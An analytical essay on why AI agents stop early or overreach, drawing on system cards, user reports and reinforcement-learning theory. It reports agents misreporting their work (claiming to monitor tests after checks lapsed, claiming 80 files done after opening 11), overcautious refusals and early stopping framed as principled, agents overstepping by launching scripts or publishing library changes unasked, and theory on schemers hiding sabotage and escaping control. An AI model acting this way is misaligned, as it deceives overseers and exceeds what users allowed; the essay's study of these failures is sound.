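A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, includes a generally favourable assessment. It reports that reckless actions and unnecessary refusals had fallen substantially since Opus 4.7, and that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported.

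The card's detailed chapters also record early stopping. *The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the card, quotes its report that Anthropic staff who tried the model before release repeatedly complained about "excessive hesitation and early stopping". The model asked unnecessary questions mid-task and sometimes told users to go to bed.

Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, review the final draft of the assessment. Mythos Preview described a pattern of Opus 4.8 stopping early and presenting this as a principled limitation. It also mentioned evidence from inside the network that Opus 4.8 was aware of taking a shortcut. Greenblatt had the impression that the models he used lacked this awareness. The two accounts concern different models, and Mythos Preview only briefly summarized the evidence, so its review doesn't settle whether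 models that stop early are aware of taking a shortcut.

Anthropic also ran four tests of diligence, and Opus 4.8 did better on them than any earlier Claude model. In one, a function limits a value, but its name and documentation give no hint of this. A diligent model traces the value through the files instead of guessing from the names. Opus 4.7 got this wrong 25% of the time, and Opus 4.8 never did. In another, the model had to summarize a coding session that contained failures a user would probably miss. Opus 4.8 left the failures out 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview.

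These results are compatible with the complaints about early stopping. Anthropic describes the tests as relatively simple "toy" evaluations with little text to read, and warns that they are less predictive of behavior on long tasks, where such failures are most likely. A model that always manages to trace a value through a few files can still give up on a two-day job.

Users reported much the same after release. *Claude Opus 4.8: Capabilities and Reactions*, a collection of their comments, quotes one who had to fight to get complex tasks finished. The user said the model's default was to do most of the work and then "document the gaps". This is more honest than calling the job complete, but it leaves the work unfinished.

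The card also contains five transcripts that Anthropic chose to illustrate how the model falls short of human researchers. In one, a user asked Opus 4.8 to watch a set of automated software tests until they passed. Over a three-day conversation, the model kept reporting in its progress summaries that it was watching, although its scheduled checks had lapsed and the user repeatedly noticed failed tests first. When the user asked directly, the model admitted that it had stopped. It may have lost track of a background process rather than decided to stop.

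In another transcript, the user wanted to run a scan and then check whether its billing figures were correct. The model solved a series of technical problems to get the scan running, reported success and asked whether there was anything else. It hadn't checked the billing figures, which were the reason for the scan. Anthropic chose these examples because they were failures, so they can't show how common such failures are.

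*The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* proposes that the same training improved the test results and caused the early stopping. On this theory, a model trained on scores learns to work hard on whatever the grader checks and to save effort elsewhere. As evidence, the blogger quotes reasoning from training in which the model lists what the grader will probably look for in a social media post. This explanation resembles the reply to Greenblatt about graders that check only part of a task.

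The theory is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Open reasoning of this kind appeared fairly early in training, and Anthropic didn't find it in the finished model. Anthropic considers the tendency worth watching but found only modest effects on behaviour. No comparable counts of early stopping exist for Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so it is unclear whether early stopping became more common as the diligence scores improved. A developer could test the theory by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, with a grader that checks all of one copy's work and only half of the other's. If the theory is right, the second copy should skip more of the work on new tasks.

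### When the harness changes and the model doesn't

In early March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 sessions to document the decline. An audit of that size can show that an agent's behaviour changed and when, but it can't by itself show whether the cause was the model or the software around it.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in that software.

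| Change | In effect (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change, which lowered the default effort from high to medium, was deliberate. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Medium effort did slightly worse in internal tests but was much faster. Most users kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

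The second was meant to save computing costs. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

The third change was an instruction to the models to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

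Anthropic doesn't discuss the models' weights directly, but it confirmed that its API, which other software uses to access the same models, was unaffected. If the weights had got worse, API users should have noticed too, so the harness is a much better explanation. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much each change contributed to the complaints.

The case suggests that, before considering reward, exploration or plasticity, an engineer should check whether a passive agent has the same policy as before but is receiving different inputs. More training would then be the wrong remedy. To check, the engineer can run the current model in last month's harness and last month's model in the current one. If both models are passive only in the current harness, there is no reason to blame training.

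The timing of the faults made them hard for users to work out. From 26 March to 7 April, two were active at once, and the second affected only sessions that had been left idle. None was active between 10 and 16 April, and then the third began. To a daily user, the agent would have seemed to get worse, recover and get worse again for no reason. Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problem at first, partly because an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions.

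These changes can't explain everything Greenblatt saw, because he also describes Opus 4.5 stopping early, and that model isn't on Anthropic's list of affected models. Observations of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code between 4 March and 10 April are harder to interpret, because the harness probably made the model look worse than it was.

A harness can also make an agent more persistent. A user quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8* reported that a mode of Claude Code called "ultracode" made the model much less lazy. The effort setting affects when an agent stops too, and it can be set too low or too high. *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Anthropic's advice that a model on too low a setting stops before it has enough evidence. On too high a setting, it keeps deliberating after the evidence has run out, which can make the answer worse.

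Saxton ran one model 18 times at low, medium and high effort on a coding task and a set of ten mathematics and counting problems. Every run got full marks, so the extra effort didn't improve the scores. High effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the coding task and about a third longer on the problems. Both tasks were small, so the results don't show how the effort setting affects longer ones.

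### Agents that do too much

The commenter who had seen models act without being asked works on AI weather forecasting. The commenter asked Opus 4.6 to prepare a script and said the script would run on another machine. The model checked for a free processor and started to launch the script itself. Another time, an Opus 4.6 agent proposed new calculations and asked for approval. The commenter replied "bye for now I'm busy", and the agent took this as permission to go ahead. A colleague's agent, apparently running on Opus 4.5, found that a software library lacked a feature it needed. The agent copied the library's code, added the feature, and published the change to the library's main version without asking.

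The commenter's theory is that early agents gave up too easily and that developers then trained them to keep going. The examples don't prove this, and the commenter admits that some of the instructions were ambiguous. But the examples involve the same two models that Greenblatt found stopping early, so a single scale from lazy to eager doesn't describe these agents well. Deciding whether to continue an assigned task is separate from deciding whether an action falls within it, and an agent can get both wrong in one session, for example by rewriting a library that nobody asked it to touch and then skipping half of the tests it was supposed to run.

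Some of this activity comes from the harness. One user quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8* complained that Claude Code started dozens of helper agents whenever he typed the word "workflow", even if he was only referring to a workflow file. Initiative can also be useful. Willison, a software developer, watched Fable 5 open test pages and take screenshots to check a fault in a web page. It even opened a dialog box that normally requires a click or a keyboard shortcut, and he couldn't at first see how.

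Agents can also persist with their assigned task for too long. In a preregistered study of 90,000 episodes, agents recognized that search results were useless but kept searching. Greenblatt's models made the opposite error when they found that they hadn't met the stopping criteria but stopped anyway. In both cases, the agents judged their situation correctly but didn't act on that judgment, so teaching them to assess their progress more accurately wouldn't be enough.

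Forcing an agent to continue has mixed results. In *Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on an NP-Hard Problem* (July 2026), Azam gave two models a hard fibre-optic network design problem, with and without a "/goal" mode that keeps an agent working towards a stated aim. The mode sometimes led a model to a better approach, but sometimes it only gave the model more time to develop a bad idea. Azam argues that such a mode can do better in most comparisons and still be a bad default.

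A long run is not a sign of success. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article, describes a test in which models tried to land a craft on a simulated moon. An Opus model worked for more than twelve hours without a result. Fable 5 took about two hours, first flying a mission into orbit to collect data for planning the landing. The Opus model persisted longer, but it seems to have failed because it planned only one step ahead.

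### More finished work

Agents now finish far more work than they did a year ago. Mollick (2026) found in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that Fable 5 would work for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long. By September, Parrott and Shipper (2026) reported in *Vibe Check* that Fable 5.1 ran for days at a time on coding problems. These are testers' impressions, and people who write about new models tend to remember the longest runs.

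The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the finished work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

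The rise doesn't show how much more persistent agents have become, because a project can fail for other reasons. Suppose the 2025 agent finished half of its projects and did 5% of those well enough, for a score of 2.5%. An agent that still abandoned half of its projects would be no more persistent, but it would score about 41% if it did 83% of the rest well enough. Better tools, a better harness or a higher effort setting could also raise the score.

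The score puts an upper bound on the harm from early stopping. An agent that succeeds on 41.3% of projects can have failed at most 58.7% of them by giving up, whereas the 2025 result allowed for up to 97.5%. To tighten this bound, researchers would have to record which failed projects the agent left with time and budget remaining, then make it continue and count how many it succeeds on.

Agents that finish a job may still put too little effort into it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. That could be disengagement, or they could have been unable to tell a good first attempt from a bad one.

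## The argument that training removes wasteful dispositions

Early stopping and low effort in current agents may look like temporary faults. Training reinforces behavior that scores higher, and an agent that gives up on work it could finish scores lower than one that doesn't, so enough training should stop agents from giving up on such work. In its strongest form, the argument is that training by reward eventually eliminates every disposition that lowers an agent's score, whatever first produced it.

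Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, makes this kind of argument about a hypothetical future agent. If the agent aims at anything other than a high score, it will sometimes score lower in training than an agent that aims only at a high score, and training will then push it towards seeking the score. For a capable agent that understands its situation, "the best way to get reinforced is to try to get reinforced". *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, predicts more generally that AI systems will end up with patterns of computation that lead to behaviour which causes training to strengthen those patterns.

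Neither source defends the strongest form of the claim. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that seeking reward would feature prominently in the agent's goals, and two colleagues gave 20% and 5%. He also lists objections, including that training has a finite number of steps and that the revealing situations may be rare. According to the essay, even dangerously capable systems probably won't behave optimally as measured by the training reward, because developers won't optimize them hard enough. *What goals will AIs have?*, an earlier version of the forecast, lists the researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Leike as supporters of the reward-seeking hypothesis, with a question mark after each name.

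### A parallel case: the cost of scheming

Carlsmith, a philosopher, examined a similar argument in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for goals that reach beyond the current task. Scheming takes reasoning that other models can skip. A schemer has to work out that scoring well serves its long-term goal and keep checking whether the time has come to escape human control. If it also sabotages work while humans supervise it, it has to hide the sabotage. This reasoning takes effort but earns no extra reward in training, so training might select against it.

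Scheming may also save parameters. Many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to score well, so a schemer's goal can be one that takes very few parameters to represent.

Carlsmith uses rough numbers to compare the extra reasoning a schemer must do with the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. If a network performs 10,000 sequential steps of computation for each input, and deciding to play along takes ten of them, the schemer loses 0.1% of the computation it could have used on the task. Representing a concept such as honesty, which a model might need for a more complicated goal, would take at most about a millionth (0.0001%) of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. The two percentages measure different things, but Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra reasoning is a bigger disadvantage than the simpler goal is an advantage.

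Carlsmith doubts that either difference is large enough to matter. The calculation may not apply to a model that can reason about its goals and work on the task in parallel, or to one with a memory, which could decide once and store the conclusion. Both differences could also be small compared with the effects of incidental choices, such as how much space a developer gives the model for written reasoning or how early training stops. He says training has a lot of "slack" if it doesn't optimize a model hard enough to be sensitive to such small differences.

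Passive dispositions can lower an agent's score far more than a schemer's ten steps do. If each task is worth one point, an agent that declines a fifth of the tasks it could complete loses an average of 0.2 points per task. Training with a lot of slack could correct this agent and still leave scheming in place. Smaller habits, such as checking a finished result once too often, may lower the score as little as scheming does.

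Carlsmith also points out that a schemer can avoid sabotage and wait for a good opportunity to escape. Until then, it can behave almost exactly like a reward-seeking model, so training has little to correct.

Extra reasoning might also disappear for a reason unrelated to reward, if gradient descent tends to favour faster computation. This tendency would be a poor safeguard against passivity, because declining a task usually takes less computation than doing it.

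### What the claim depends on

Training removes a wasteful disposition only if the disposition leads to less training reward than what the agent would currently do instead. Kim and colleagues' visual agent became more accurate as it stopped zooming in, so the reward did little to encourage zooming again. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, one model lost accuracy on new problems because it gave up its tool, yet its training reward rose while it was giving the tool up.

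The disposition must also affect behavior during training for training to remove it. Fable 5.2 stopped early more often when a shortcut was available. If the shortcut caused the difference, training on tasks without shortcuts would not directly discourage this behavior.

Training can reinforce better behaviour only if it appears in the rollouts. Models that had almost never seen a player switch from the key to the hammer didn't learn to switch without a much larger training budget. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly argues that many current models probably finish training without some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Limited exploration can therefore preserve honest habits as well as lazy ones.

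Training can remove a wasteful disposition only if the network can still change. The simulated ant that lost its plasticity kept failing even though the reward for walking stayed the same.

When these conditions hold, idleness can disappear quickly. In Che and colleagues' control run, the 7B model became much more likely to answer questions it could get right after only ten updates. Declining those questions earned less reward than answering them, the model still answered often enough to learn this, and there were no penalties on hard questions to discourage it from answering.

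Two more conditions need a closer look. The disposition must lower reward enough to stand out from random variation, and the improvement must carry over to situations outside training.

### How large the cost has to be

Rewards vary from one rollout to the next even if the agent's habits stay the same. Suppose an agent passes half of its tasks and each task is scored 0 or 1, so the standard deviation of its reward, s, is 0.5. A wasteful habit lowers its average score by c = 0.001, which means one extra failure per thousand tasks. A researcher who compares n rollouts with the habit and n without it gets a difference with a standard error of

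s × √(2/n)

This equals c when n = 2s²/c². In the example, that is 2 × 0.25 / 0.000001, or 500,000 rollouts of each kind. Even then, the wasteful rollouts would have the higher average about 16% of the time by chance. Reducing that to about 2% would take two million of each kind.

The table gives the number of rollouts of each kind at which the cost equals one standard error. A standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to an agent that passes about 99% of its tasks.

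| Cost of the habit | Agent passes half its tasks (s = 0.5) | Agent passes 99% (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.0001 | 50 million | 2 million |

A schemer's extra reasoning could belong near the bottom of the table. If doubling an agent's computation raised its success rate by five percentage points, losing 0.1% of its computation to that reasoning would lower the rate by about 0.007 percentage points. For an agent that passes half its tasks, that difference would equal one standard error only after about 100 million rollouts with the extra reasoning and 100 million without it.

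Small losses of reward are even harder to detect when they occur only in rare situations. In a run of 25 million rollouts, a situation that arises once in 10,000 rollouts comes up about 2,500 times. If the agent shows the habit in half of those cases, any loss below about 0.02 is smaller than one standard error. In a team with a shared reward, variation in the partner's work also makes the loss from a lazy agent harder to detect.

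### When a small effect can accumulate

Policy gradient training makes a small change to the model after every batch, even when the batch gives no statistically clear result. Many changes that are each too small to distinguish from noise can still add up, because the total expected change grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, N, while the random part grows only in proportion to √N.

In the two-action case, let the agent show the habit half the time, and let each rollout change v by a step size η times the advantage and the gradient. With a cost of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.5, after N rollouts

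- the average push has moved v by about 0.00025 × η × N
- the random changes have moved v by a typical 0.25 × η × √N

The push and the random part are equal at a million rollouts, which matches the earlier figure of 500,000 of each kind. At 100 million, the push is ten times the random part.

The step size, η, matters too. At η = 0.0001, 100 million rollouts reduce the habit from 50% to about 13% of attempts, allowing for the gradient shrinking as the habit gets rarer. At η = 0.01, random changes alone could move v by 2.5 in the first million rollouts, enough to raise the habit to 92% or lower it to 8%. Near either extreme, the gradient that could correct it is weaker. Training therefore removes a slightly wasteful habit most reliably over long runs with small steps.

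The pushes must also keep acting on the same tendency. If the agent has one general tendency to hesitate, every task contributes to correcting it. If it has a separate habit for each type of task, each habit gets evidence only from its own type. But a shared tendency also lets a few tasks outweigh the rest. If hesitating lowers reward by 0.001 on most tasks but raises it by 0.05 on one task in twenty, it raises reward on average, so training strengthens hesitation everywhere.

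A KL anchor can stop the accumulation altogether. Che and colleagues show that if a single decision has its own parameter, training settles where

v = v₀ + D/β

Suppose a habit starts at 50% (v₀ = 0.5) and causes an average loss of 0.001 (D = −0.001). Training can reduce it to about 27% with an anchor of β = 0.001, but only to about 49.4% with β = 0.04, however long training continues. The anchor therefore limits how far training can reduce habits that cause small losses, although many current agents train without one.

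Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a tiny penalty can also have as much effect as a large one. If all eight rollouts in a group succeed but one receives an explicit penalty of 0.001 for an unnecessary tool call, training discourages that rollout as strongly as if it had been the only one to fail. If four of the eight rollouts fail, the same penalty changes an advantage by only about 0.002. GRPO could therefore very quickly remove wasteful behavior that is explicitly penalized on tasks an agent has mastered.

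This amplification requires the penalty to appear in the reward each time. A habit that causes one extra failure per thousand tasks lowers the average reward by the same amount, but doesn't affect the reward in the other 999 rollouts. A trainer who wants to remove a small waste might therefore do better to measure and penalize it directly than to wait for it to affect the success rate. If this penalty also discouraged useful steps, it would have the same problem as the length penalty.

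### Whether the improvement carries over

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what agents carry over from training to unfamiliar situations. They trained agents to walk through small mazes to an object with a particular colour and shape. Reaching the object earned one point, every other step subtracted 0.1 points, and an attempt ended after 200 steps.

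The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each for three million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another three million steps on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. They tested all 108 in new mazes that contained two objects, with 100 attempts for each of 276 different pairs. They also trained 190 agents with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward.

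The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage, even when the second goal didn't share the relevant feature. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, in addition to crosses.

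Brown and Young explain this with a small mathematical model. Each feature has a value, and the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training changes these values until the current goal is worth a fixed amount. If all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other, the rule is

new values = old values + φ × (target − old value of the goal) / (number of features in the goal)

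where φ is 1 for each feature the goal has and 0 for every other feature. Let the target be 2 and all values start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a red cross, its red colour already supplies 1 of the 2 points, so training adds only 0.5 each to red and cross. The final values are 1.5 for red, 1 for diamond and 0.5 for cross. Offered a blue diamond or a blue cross, the agent would prefer the diamond, even though its latest training was on crosses.

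The researchers observed the same pattern. When both goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new feature. Brown and Young note that this is consistent with research on plasticity loss. Their full model, which allows for differences between features, correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of clear-cut cases. A version that ignored everything before the last stage was right in 77%, and a version that used both stages but ignored their order was right in 87%. An agent's overall training history therefore usually mattered more than the order of the stages.

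The agents could still change when their reward required it. At the start of the second stage, their reward often dropped and then recovered quickly. In the runs without distractors, the new mazes no longer contained the first goal, so the agents' old preferences could survive without reducing their reward. In the model, training with an unrewarded object present lowers the value of that object's features. This suggests that a trainer could weaken an old preference by placing the old goal in the new mazes as a distractor.

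In the test mazes, agents typically didn't pursue most of the objects, although spending a whole attempt without reaching the goal would have lost them about 20 points in training. Agents trained on more varied features pursued more objects. The inactivity wasn't necessarily wasteful, because the reward had never specified which unfamiliar objects were worth reaching. But it suggests that an agent can learn to act promptly in one setting without gaining a general tendency to act.

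The study used toy mazes, one kind of network and one training algorithm, and the researchers trained each agent only once. Language models start with far more knowledge and train on more varied tasks, so they may generalize better. The study is good evidence that improvements can fail to carry over, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens in larger systems.

### Agents that score alike

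Even if training removed every disposition that lowered reward, several dispositions could remain because they score equally well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a coding agent whose reward combines test results with a score from another model. An agent that wants reward would try to maximize this total. An agent with a long-term goal would too, if it expected that being preserved by training would give it more influence over that goal. A collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model, could lead to the same behaviour and so earn the same reward.

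The May 2026 follow-up *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that similar or identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. The same could apply to effort. One coding agent might work hard because it cares about finishing the job, and another because it expects a grader to check the result. If the grader checked everything in training, both would score the same, but the second might stop early on a job that nobody will check. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety laboratory Apollo Research, reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions in training could shape future models.

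One reply is that the agents wouldn't score exactly alike. A schemer spends effort on extra reasoning, and if it misjudges whether it is in training, it could reveal itself and be penalized. Carlsmith adds a more speculative argument, but gives it little weight. If two people stack bricks for a million years, the one who loves it will probably do it better than the one who is waiting to be paid, because someone with a direct interest in a task may develop a feel for its details that a person with an ulterior motive lacks. For either reply to work, the schemer's disadvantage also has to be large enough for training to detect.

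Another reply is that training may remove a motive the agent never acts on. The essay suggests that a schemer that pursues only reward in training might become an agent that simply wants reward, because a network without the unused long-term goal would be simpler. In Brown and Young's mazes, however, unused preferences survived three million steps of further training, which is some evidence against relying on this. In policy gradient training, reward does not change a part of the network that affects no action. To remove that part, training would need some other pressure, such as a penalty on large weights, or would have to overwrite it by accident.

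Motives that earn equal reward also aren't necessarily equally likely to emerge from training. The essay compares reward to evidence in Bayesian reasoning, where the result also depends on the starting odds. Pretraining affects those odds, and so might any tendency of gradient descent to find simple or fast solutions. The essay notes that pretraining still substantially influences current models after reinforcement learning. A model that learned from its pretraining text to finish tasks could therefore keep doing so even if a lazier motive would earn the same reward.

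The follow-up essay identifies a larger gap in the theory, which leaves out how an agent's own reflection might change its motives. By thinking about its situation, an agent could come to value effort either more or less, without any difference in reward causing the change.

### Selection by developers

Gradient descent shapes a released agent, and so do its developers, who compare runs, discard the bad ones, change rewards and decide which model to release. Kokotajlo compares gradient descent to learning within a person's lifetime, and developers' choice among models and training methods to natural selection.

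Developers can remove passivity that gradient descent can't. If an agent never tries the better behaviour, they can show it examples. If its network has lost plasticity, they can return to an earlier copy or start again. If the agent earns more reward by staying idle, they can change the reward, as the team training the simulated robot hand did when it loosened the safety limit that had left the hand motionless. Verma changed the setup after the first coding model collapsed, instead of continuing the same run.

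This makes the claim much more plausible for released systems than for individual training runs. Suppose 20% of a company's runs produce a passive agent, and its tests catch 90% of those. Of the agents that pass, 2 in 82, or about 2.4%, are passive. Customers would therefore see very little passivity even if gradient descent had removed none.

Testing removes only the passive agents it detects. If the tests use short tasks and the agents give up only on long ones, the tests might detect 10% of the passive agents. About 18% of the agents that pass would then be passive, almost the same share as before testing. Anthropic says its diligence tests for Opus 4.8 had this kind of limitation.

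Tests can also distinguish between agents that score alike in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour. An agent that wants only reward accepts the offer, which reveals its motive. To study effort, a developer could offer full reward for abandoning a task that the instructions say to finish. An agent that cares about the reward would stop, while one that cares about the task or the instructions would continue.

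An agent that wants to be released has a reason to refuse the offer whatever its other goals, so such tests could favour agents that hide their motives well. Developers can also overfit to a test by repeatedly training away the faults it reveals. The agent may then learn to behave well only when it recognizes a test, and the essay suggests that this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

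Developers choose which agents to release, which also biases the evidence about training. Someone who studies only released agents will see few severe collapses and may credit gradient descent with removing them, when developers may have discarded those runs. Published research can overrepresent collapses, because a dramatic collapse makes a more interesting paper than an uneventful run. Neither source gives a reliable estimate of how often ordinary training makes an agent passive.

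The length of experiments is another source of bias. Kim and colleagues reported results only up to 100 steps, after which accuracy no longer improved reliably. They also ended a run if a single update needed more than ten attempts to find usable groups of rollouts, because continuing would have taken too much computing time. These limits are sensible, but they leave open how the agent would have behaved with more training. Che and colleagues' 7B run recovered after update 1,000, so a trainer who stopped it there would have recorded its collapse as permanent.

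To find out what continued training does by itself, a developer would have to continue a random sample of passive runs without changing the reward, the data or the network, and report the runs that stayed passive, including those that would never have led to a product.

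## Whether deliberately trained restraint would last

The passivity described so far was a fault, but designers might want some restraint. An agent that does what it was asked and then stops is less likely to gather resources or resist being switched off. But restraint can lower an agent's score, so training might remove it along with the unwanted passivity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI safety researchers who expect superhuman AI to be catastrophic, argue that trained restraint wouldn't last. They make this case in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mainly in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*. Part of the argument is about how companies train agents now, and part is a prediction about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

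### Useful work rewards persistence

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* that AI companies have already retrained lazy models to push harder. They expect companies to keep training for initiative because harder tasks, such as developing medical cures, require more of it.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives the example of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI reinforced chains of thought that ended in right answers, and the model learned to notice errors, backtrack and look for other approaches. Yudkowsky counts these habits as parts of trying hard. Soares had argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that an AI must robustly pursue some target to do well on long tasks, though not necessarily the one its trainers intended.

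Agents that once gave up within minutes can now work for days, which is good evidence for this part of the case. But the pressure to persist hasn't eliminated laziness. Fortune (2026) notes that users have complained of it since 2023, and describes a recent case in which Claude reported finishing work on 80 files after opening only 11.

### Laziness or a lack of easy options

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an agent may seem unambitious only because ambitious options are too hard for it. Many people who seem lazy eagerly gather resources in a board game, and someone who claims to have no great ambitions might still ask a friendly genie to wipe out malaria.

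The same applies to an agent that is penalized for every step. If it becomes more capable, each further step is more likely to succeed, so it may continue where it once stopped, even though its goals haven't changed.

The argument is weaker for an agent that gains nothing from further work. If it wants only one report, it has no use for an easy way to write a thousand more. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article on a site about AI alignment, replies that such an agent could still work to become more certain of success. An agent that wants at least one pink car would prefer a 99.99% chance of having one to a 99.9% chance. But if the car is worth one point, the extra certainty is worth only 0.0009 points, so a penalty of 0.01 points per step would make the agent stop. The reply works only if the penalty for extra effort is almost zero.

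Researchers could test this part of the case on current models. They could take an agent that stops early, give it tools that make further work much easier, and see whether it only finishes the task or also does more than it was asked.

### A lazy agent with a tireless helper

In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a lazy superintelligence to create a harder-working servant if it could do so easily, as a lazy person might. They add that it might also "cure" itself of laziness if that took little effort.

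Armstrong (2011) made an early version of this argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score is high enough, while a maximizer always chooses the plan with the highest expected score. A satisficer with an acceptable plan could instead hand the job to a maximizer with the same goal, which should do at least as well. This would save effort if creating the maximizer is easier than carrying out the plan.

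Suppose an agent has to answer at least 95 of 100 letters and accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. It can choose from three plans, with effort measured in arbitrary units.

| Plan | Chance of success | Agent's own effort | Total effort, including the helper's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the letters itself | 96% | 100 | 100 |
| Build a helper that stops after 95 letters | 96% | 15 | 110 |
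| Build a helper that never stops improving its results | 99.9% | 10 | 100,000 |

All three plans are good enough. If the agent chooses among them at random, it builds the tireless helper a third of the time. If it prefers the plan that takes the least of its own effort, it always builds the tireless helper, so laziness makes the outcome worse.

To rule this out, the agent must also want to keep total effort below a limit, counting its own work and the work of everything it creates or sets in motion, even after the task is done. With a limit of 150 units, it could answer the letters itself or build the limited helper, but not the tireless one. The same limit must apply to any new version of the agent, or it could remove the limit by rewriting itself. Arbital likewise suggests that building another mild agent could be acceptable, while the work of a less mild one should count against the limit.

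The delegation argument therefore shows that "do just enough" is an incomplete instruction, but not that every restrained agent would build a helper that never stops working. The remaining difficulty is measuring effort, because a simple count of the agent's own computation would miss any work it hired another company's service to do or persuaded a person to do.

One commenter on Armstrong's essay described a case in which becoming a maximizer is the only acceptable plan. An agent wants an average of at least nine paperclips. A coin toss decides whether it gets eight or is offered nine, and if it refuses the nine, it can get ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, for an average of 8.5, while a maximizer would refuse it and take the ten, for an average of nine. But an agent that chose its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine without changing itself.

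Another possible safeguard is a quantilizer, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor that Arbital also discusses. In a simple version, the agent picks at random from the best 1% of the plans it might ordinarily choose. This makes any plan at most 100 times as likely as before. If one ordinary plan in a million creates a tireless helper, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. The same restriction limits what the agent can achieve, because it will seldom choose a brilliant plan that is equally rare.

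Current agents such as Kimi K2.5 already delegate, so the first step of the argument is realistic. But this is not evidence that a restrained agent would create helpers more driven than itself.

### Is restraint too complicated to last?

Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction about superintelligence mainly on the claim that plain pursuit of a goal is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pursuit with limits on effort, precision and the creation of harder-working agents. They accept that training could produce some real laziness, but expect it to be "something like a surface patch". They don't think it would survive as developers pushed the AI to become capable of curing cancer, and as the AI reflected on itself and changed how it worked.

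The example of the letter-answering agent gives this claim some support, because a workable limit on the agent had to cover its helpers, its later effort and changes to the agent itself. But a complicated rule can last if developers reward it in every stage of training.

An agent's own reflection could still remove the limit without any change in reward. Yudkowsky and Soares call their claim a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but they don't cite an experiment that follows a restrained agent through such changes. The claim remains a theoretical prediction, and the success of today's persistent agents is only weak evidence for it.

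### Could limited aims arise easily?

Someone replying to Greenblatt's observations of early stopping took them as a sign that satisficers might arise more naturally than maximizers. There is a good argument for this. Most training tasks end, and an agent that has finished one can't earn the reward again by continuing. If each extra step lowers the reward, training favours stopping. Training can therefore teach an agent both to work hard on a task and to stop when it is done, without a special rule.

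Current models often behave this way. In another online discussion, one participant argued that they stop when a task seems finished and don't keep working to become more certain of success. Another replied that they stop mainly because they handle long contexts badly, and that a more capable model with the same values would act like a maximizer. Early stopping alone can't settle the disagreement, because an agent with a limited aim and an agent that can't make further progress may stop at the same point.

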